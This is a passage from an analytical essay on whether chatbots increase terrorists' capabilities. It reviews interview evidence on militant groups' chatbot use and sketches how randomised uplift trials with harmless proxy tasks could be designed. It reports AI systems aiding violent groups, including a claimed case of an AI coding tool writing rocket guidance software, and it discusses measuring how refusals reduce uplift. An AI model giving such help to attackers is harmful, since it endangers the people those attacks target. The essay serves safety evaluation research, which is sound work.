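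This makes it hard to dismiss the claim that both factions used chatbots in an organised way. The claim that chatbots made them more dangerous is harder to check. The factions' agreement is weaker evidence for this second claim, because trainers who believed in AI had taught both of them, and that shared enthusiasm could bias both sets of memories. One former member told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything". Others said that the chatbots sometimes refused their requests.

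Ingram points out that the evidence is testimony, not server logs. Chat records would show what the fighters asked, when they asked it, and whether the answers were good. They would also correct errors of memory. Someone describing a raid two years later may remember only the advice that worked, or may credit a chatbot with an idea that a member of the AI unit added while passing the answer on.

Incentives could distort the accounts in several directions. A commander who ran an AI unit has reason to make it sound important. A man who built bombs may prefer to say that he learned how from a machine, while someone who fears prosecution may leave out the worst uses. The interviewer's questions could also skew the answers. Thurston, in *Boko Haram Is Boring and Deadly*, suspects that Juelich sought sensational answers about chemical and biological weapons, and notes that many of the examples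 concern everyday problems such as faulty rifles.

The interviews also have a selection problem, because nobody can interview a fighter who died following a chatbot's advice. Thurston points to a passage in Juelich's report in which interviewees mention inaccurate answers, and deaths while fighters were trying out actions AI had suggested. Juelich writes there that such deaths are normal in an insurgency and that the interviewees thought AI had made them rarer. The interviewees may be right, but the sample excludes the people the advice harmed most.

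### Trial and error as a baseline

When a former commander says that AI replaced trial and error, he is using the group's own past as a baseline. This baseline is very realistic in one way, because it includes the group's actual weapons, money and skills, which no control arm of students could reproduce. But it is uncontrolled, since other things also changed when the chatbots arrived.

The foreign trainers are the clearest example. Besides teaching fighters to use AI, they brought laptops, contacts and experience of war. Juelich observes that AI know-how spreads along the same routes that weapons skills and battlefield tactics have long followed. A commander who fought better after a training session may have learned more from the trainer than from the chatbot. The group also gained experience, and the army it was fighting changed its defences.

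A second difficulty is that people ask for help after things go wrong. Suppose a group succeeds in 40% of its raids whatever advice it gets, and consults a chatbot only after a failure. The raids just before a consultation will all have failed, and 40% of the raids just after one will succeed. It will seem to the fighters that the chatbot raised their success rate from 0% to 40%, even though it had no effect. The attack in which 60 of 200 men died may be an example, since losses that heavy are a strong reason to try smaller units with or without a chatbot.

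Measured uplift also depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline. Thurston finds Juelich's evidence on how the group used the internet before AI fairly thin. If the group had barely searched the web, a comparison with trial and error measures the combined effect of chatbots and internet research. He also suggests that a contrarian could argue the internet was more useful to jihadists ten years ago, before it filled with junk content. In that case, a chatbot could give large uplift over today's search engines and still leave the group no better informed than it was in 2016.

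Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Thurston wishes the study had at least sketched a way to check for battlefield effects, for example with published counts of conflict deaths, although he concedes that isolating the effect of AI would be remarkably difficult. One possible way is to compare units trained early with units still waiting for training. HSToday dates the sessions in Islamic State West Africa Province to between 2023 and 2025, so some commanders may have had access well before others. If the success rate of raids rose from 30% to 45% for the early units and from 30% to 40% for those still waiting, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points instead of 15. That estimate would still be misleading if the trainers had picked the most promising commanders first.

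### The sceptics and the evidence since

In May 2026, two months before Juelich's study came out, sceptics could argue that generative AI made terrorists more efficient without greatly increasing what they could do. Chatbots speed up research on targets, but terrorists had already been doing that research on their laptops for years. Chatbots' invented answers cause them trouble, and they have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and reliable. Researchers also cannot confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite decades of warnings about cyberterrorism. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, similarly criticises a habit of portraying extremists as quick and skilled adopters of technology.

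Juelich's interviews weaken one part of this case. If her interviewees are right, at least one group adopted AI quickly and built it into its operations. Low internet use also matters less than it seemed. Only about 13% of people in Chad, one of the countries where Boko Haram operates, were online in 2025, but a group needs only a few connected specialists to ask questions for everyone else.

The interviews weaken the argument about capability much less. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that they supported his own findings that AI is a "force multiplier" and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. Thred's *Terrorists are leveraging AI and its becoming harder to stay ahead* quotes Adam Hadley, who takes the danger seriously, as saying that terrorists use AI to accelerate existing activities, not to revolutionise what they can do. Juelich's own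 article offers a possible counterexample, in which the Houthis in Yemen used Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. That looks more like a replacement for scarce expertise than a saving of time, but it doesn't show whether the Houthis could have found an engineer.

The sceptics' distinction between efficiency and capability is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a plotter runs a 5% risk each week of being caught or losing his nerve. If he needs ten weeks to prepare, his chance of reaching the attack is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a chatbot cuts the preparation to four weeks, the chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Attacks by people like him would become about a third more common, even though he learned nothing from the chatbot that he could not have learned without it.

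Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, took a cautious view in his annual report for 2023, published in July 2025. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* quotes him as saying that gains in attack planning "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and reports that he expected them to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. According to LADbible, he knew of only one case in which a chatbot had taken part in a conversation about planning an attack. The Las Vegas police had described another case six months before the report was published, so he was presumably using a narrower definition or older information.

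The Red Fort bombing and Juelich's interviews contradict the description "purely theoretical". "Incremental" fits the evidence much better, since almost everything her interviewees describe is a modest improvement to something the group already did. Hall's view that lone attackers gain more is still open. Juelich found an organised group investing heavily in AI, so it presumably sees a benefit, but nobody has compared that benefit with what a person acting alone gains. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that chatbots are taking on some new roles in lone attacks, although he doesn't think they have replaced the human planners who used to coach attackers online.

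Hall also noted that a chatbot could save a plotter from having to download instructions. In Britain, possessing them can itself be a crime, and police have often used that offence to arrest people before an attack. A plotter who asks a chatbot instead may leave police no manual to find, which would help him even if every answer came from a public website. Unless the model runs on his own computer, he leaves a chat history, which could make him easier or harder to catch depending on who reads it in time.

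## How a trial of terrorist attack planning could be designed

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues is the closest published parallel to a trial of terrorist planning. Most of its participants planned in the role of a lone attacker, but none planned a conventional attack. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, none of which concerns conventional attacks. Eight concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one concerns cybersecurity. A trial of conventional attack planning could still exist in secret. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably stay unpublished because of security or commercial concerns.

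A public trial of conventional attack planning is therefore a proposal, although biosecurity researchers have already used many of its parts.

### Three arms, and a case for a fourth

In the proposed trial, every participant would have a search engine without AI features. The first arm would have nothing else. The second would also have a vetted set of existing guides to the task, and the third would have the guides and a chatbot. The table also includes an optional fourth arm and invented success rates.

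| Arm | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search | 10% |
| Search and guides | 18% |
| Search, guides and chatbot | 20% |
| Search and chatbot (optional) | 18% |

With only the first three arms, the researchers would learn that the chatbot adds 2 percentage points for someone who already has good guides, but not that it adds 8 points for someone who has none. A beginner may well have none, since Stenersen found that good manuals were hard to tell from bad ones. The fourth arm is therefore worth including, even though it requires a third more participants.

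The people who vet the guides should remove anything dangerous but keep a realistic share of mistakes. If they corrected every error, the second arm would have better guides than any plotter is likely to find, and the chatbot would look less useful than it is.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend giving the task to the chatbot alone. This needs no volunteers, and it shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the chatbot's work.

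### Who would take part

Terrorists will not volunteer for a trial, so researchers have to assume which of the terrorists' traits matter, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out. For a lone attacker, the relevant traits probably include practical skill, experience with chatbots and having nobody to ask.

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no technical training from three of their four groups because they could not act on instructions for a complex weapon. That rule would make little sense for conventional attacks, many of which need no technical training. A trial of planning for conventional attacks should instead recruit adults with varied schooling and exclude only those who already know the task well.

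An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used a chatbot would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers should therefore measure participants' experience with chatbots before assigning them, then randomise experienced and inexperienced people separately so that each arm gets the same mix. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance experience across their groups. They call their study a randomised trial but do not describe how they randomly assigned people, and researchers running a new trial should publish this.

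*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. According to the review, lone actors are likely to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put the information to use. A trial of people working alone would provide little evidence of uplift for such groups.

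### Harmless tasks that resemble planning

Biologists can replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one and keep most of the laboratory work the same, as Hong and colleagues did. Conventional attacks have no substitute that close, so proxy tasks would have to test more general skills. Participants could plan a charity bicycle tour through a region they have never visited, on a fixed budget, and build a small weather station from a kit that includes some wrong parts. Planning the tour would test research, budgeting and scheduling. Building the weather station would test whether people can follow instructions and fix their own mistakes. Neither task would test secrecy or willingness to hurt anyone.

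Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check how far researchers can trust a proxy task. Experts rate tasks on features such as complexity, required knowledge and the time they take, and a formula turns the ratings into a similarity score. Researchers then test whether results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks, and accept the proxy only if it explains more than a set share of the variation in new data, such as 25%. In the paper's worked example, which uses hypothetical numbers, a proxy has an 88% chance of being valid.

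If performance on the two tasks predicted success on ten other harmless projects, researchers would know that the tasks measure a general skill. They would still have to assume that attack planning depends on the same skill, because nobody can measure uplift on real attacks.

### Time, tools and cheating

Participants could have two weeks, and the researchers could record when each person finishes. This would give success rates after one day, three days and two weeks. Zhang and colleagues collected people's best answers at regular intervals. Collecting answers this way can also show when a chatbot stops helping or starts to mislead.

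The chatbot should stay the same throughout the trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse many more requests after an unannounced update. Such a change during a long trial could make the chatbot look less useful than it was at the start.

People in the arms without a chatbot may use one at home. The experts suggested lending participants laptops that block chatbots, keeping the groups on separate schedules, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. The researchers could then repeat the analysis without those who admitted to cheating. They should still report the result for all participants, because cheaters may differ from the rest in skill or determination.

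### Grading without knowing who had the chatbot

Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts grade each plan, and added another when two scores were far apart. Every participant filled in the same form, and staff deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the experts saw the plans. A trial with the bicycle tour could copy this procedure, using experienced tour organisers as graders. The weather station hardly needs graders, because staff can check directly whether it records the right temperature.

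Chatbots have a recognisable style, so the researchers should also ask graders to guess which plans were made with a chatbot's help. If the graders guess correctly far more often than chance, the blinding failed.

Participants will always know whether they have a chatbot, since no placebo exists. Those who have one may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those without one may give up early. The researchers could ask participants beforehand how much they expect a chatbot to help, then check whether their answers predict the results.

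### Outcomes fixed in advance

The main outcome could be whether a person completes both tasks within two weeks. The researchers would also record the time taken, the number of serious errors, and how many of those errors the person noticed and corrected. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. A single total score could hide that a chatbot improves people's plans but makes their repairs worse.

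*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests splitting a long task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. A person who cannot assemble the weather station would receive a finished one and try to calibrate it. Otherwise, only the people who did well at the start would reach the later segments, and the trial would provide little data on everyone else.

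The researchers should register all of this before collecting data, so they cannot pick a favourable outcome afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep secure registers for trials whose methods are too sensitive to publish.

### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two success rates, this formula gives the approximate number of people in each arm:

*n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

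Here *p₁* is the success rate without the chatbot and *p₂* is the rate with it. The 7.85 corresponds to a significance threshold of 5% and a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 10% to 20%:

*7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 200*

For a rise from 5% to 7%:

*7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200*

The second trial needs 11 times as many people because the gap is a fifth as wide and the formula divides by its square. (The lower success rates make up for part of this.)

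Researchers disagree about whether these standards are strict enough. Vaccaro and colleagues want a power of at least 95%, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance threshold of 0.5%. Either change alone would raise the two figures to roughly 330 and 3,700, and both together would raise them to about 500 and 5,600. For a safety test, higher power seems the better use of extra participants.

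Small studies that report no effect deserve little weight. With 110 participants, the median in Paskov and colleagues' sample, a trial with two equal arms has only about a 30% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%.

To claim that a chatbot is safe, researchers need a different test, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. Researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would matter, then check whether the data rule out that much. If the chatbot has no effect and 10% of people succeed with or without it, a trial would need about 450 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 percentage points, and about 2,800 per arm to rule out 2 points. Both figures assume a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out that much uplift.

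Recruiting so many people is hard. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. At that rate, a three-arm trial with 200 people per arm would take about 8,000 invitations, and one with 2,200 per arm would take about 88,000. The smaller trial looks feasible for a government or a large company, but the larger one probably is not.

If the researchers compared average scores instead of success rates, about 63 people per arm would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a standard deviation. But a higher average score may not mean that more people succeed.

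### What transfers badly from biology

In the laboratory trial, few people completed the main sequence of tasks, so a good chatbot had plenty of room to help. Many conventional attacks, however, need so little knowledge that the control arm may already score near the maximum. *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2020) found that 81.6% of the lone attackers it studied from before 11 September 2001 used firearms, and 76.3% of the attacks were fatal. These figures leave out people who gave up or were caught early, so they overstate how often would-be attackers succeed. But they suggest that attackers could often kill without technical instruction.

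If 90% of the control arm succeeds, even a perfect chatbot can raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points. Researchers could choose harder tasks that more people fail, but the results would then apply only to plots of similar difficulty. A sensible compromise is to include one easy task and one hard one and report the results separately. On the easy task, the time taken would probably be more informative than the success rate.

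Volunteers also lack an attacker's motive. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a one-page profile of the attacker's life and motives to help them play the role, but reading a profile does not give anyone a real grievance. Paying people for success would make them try harder, although Paskov and colleagues note that it would also tempt people in the control arm to cheat. Without a real motive, the trial could overstate uplift, because a chatbot may keep a bored volunteer going when an obsessed attacker would have continued without it. It could also understate uplift, because an attacker may spend months asking questions that a volunteer would never think of.

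Researchers cannot ethically assign people who are drawn to violence to a chatbot that encourages them. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using the gradual introduction of new products as a natural experiment, and developers could do the same with new protections. For example, a company could introduce, region by region, a chatbot that flatters users less, so that everybody would eventually get the protection. Attacks are too rare to serve as the outcome, but researchers could compare how often users in crisis accept a referral to a helpline in regions with and without the new chatbot.

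### With and without safeguards

A chatbot would not normally refuse questions about a weather station, so a trial with harmless tasks estimates the help available from a chatbot whose safeguards are missing or have failed. This is the right estimate for an open-weight model without safety training, but it exaggerates the help a person would get from a chatbot that usually refuses harmful requests.

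To study refusals safely, researchers could tell the chatbot to decline every question about wiring. Suppose 10% of people succeed with search alone, 20% with the normal chatbot and 12% with the restricted one. The refusals would then have removed 8 of the 10 percentage points of uplift. This would show how much refusals reduce uplift when they work, but not how often real safeguards work, which prompt tests are better suited to measure.

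### Law and ethics

In the United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such material online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose. Courts have limited the offence to material that by its nature offers practical help to terrorists. An ordinary map does not count, but a realistic attack plan written for a trial might.

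A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. Under the Act, reasonable excuses include academic research, journalism, and cases where the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the material contained such information. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. It is less clear whether a company's product test would count as academic research, although the company could argue that it had another reasonable excuse. Researchers who want to use real attack plans should first get legal advice and record why they need each document. Giving such material to participants may raise separate questions under the Terrorism Act 2006, which covers the distribution of terrorist publications.

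Harmless proxy tasks avoid most of these problems and are easier on participants. Spending a day writing in the voice of a killer may be distressing, and a few applicants may have an unhealthy interest in the subject. An ethics committee should ask how the researchers will screen applicants, let people stop without losing their pay, and support anyone who is upset. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also recommends formal review.

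The committee should also ask what happens if a participant reveals a real plot. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act, it can be an offence not to give the police information that might help prevent an act of terrorism. British researchers therefore cannot promise complete confidentiality, and they should explain this in the consent form.

A trial may produce results that are too dangerous to publish in full. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favour giving different readers different levels of detail, with advice from a board that includes security specialists. The public could see the design, the number of participants and the success rates, while only vetted reviewers could see the chat records. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that researchers should make stronger claims only when outsiders can check more of the work. An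 independent auditor could check the work by rerunning the analysis on the confidential data. If the trial found large uplift, the researchers should tell the developer before publishing.

### Cheaper partial designs

Researchers who lack the resources for a full trial could compare dossiers instead. Ten people would each compile eight dossiers, four using only a search engine and four using both a search engine and a chatbot, and spend the same time on each. Different people would use the chatbot for different topics, so that easy topics and skilled compilers would not skew the comparison. Experts would then grade all 80 dossiers for accuracy, completeness and errors, without knowing which ones involved a chatbot.

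This study could show whether a chatbot helps people collect better information in the same time. Real people would do the searching, so it would avoid doubts about whether an AI agent can stand in for a beginner. But it could not show whether anyone could act on the dossiers, and ten compilers are too few to represent all would-be attackers. A government body with the necessary legal authority could run the study on real terrorism topics, since nobody has to carry out the instructions.

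Structured expert estimates are cheaper still. A dozen specialists would privately estimate the chance of success at each stage of a plot, first for plotters with only a search engine and then for plotters who also have a chatbot. They would read one another's reasons without names attached and revise their figures. This could show where informed people disagree, and so which stage most needs a trial, but it would not measure uplift. Specialists can be badly wrong, as the virologists were about the laboratory trial. The organisers could include questions whose answers they already know, such as the results of an unpublished proxy trial, and give more weight to specialists who do well on them.

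Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a third shortcut, predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests. They would fit a statistical model to past trials and run a new trial mainly when the predicted uplift is high. This could save a great deal of time, since developers release models much faster than researchers can run trials. But their table of past evaluations gives uplift ratios for only five studies, which used different tasks and scoring, so a reliable forecast is not yet possible. Researchers would first have to repeat the same trial with several generations of chatbots.
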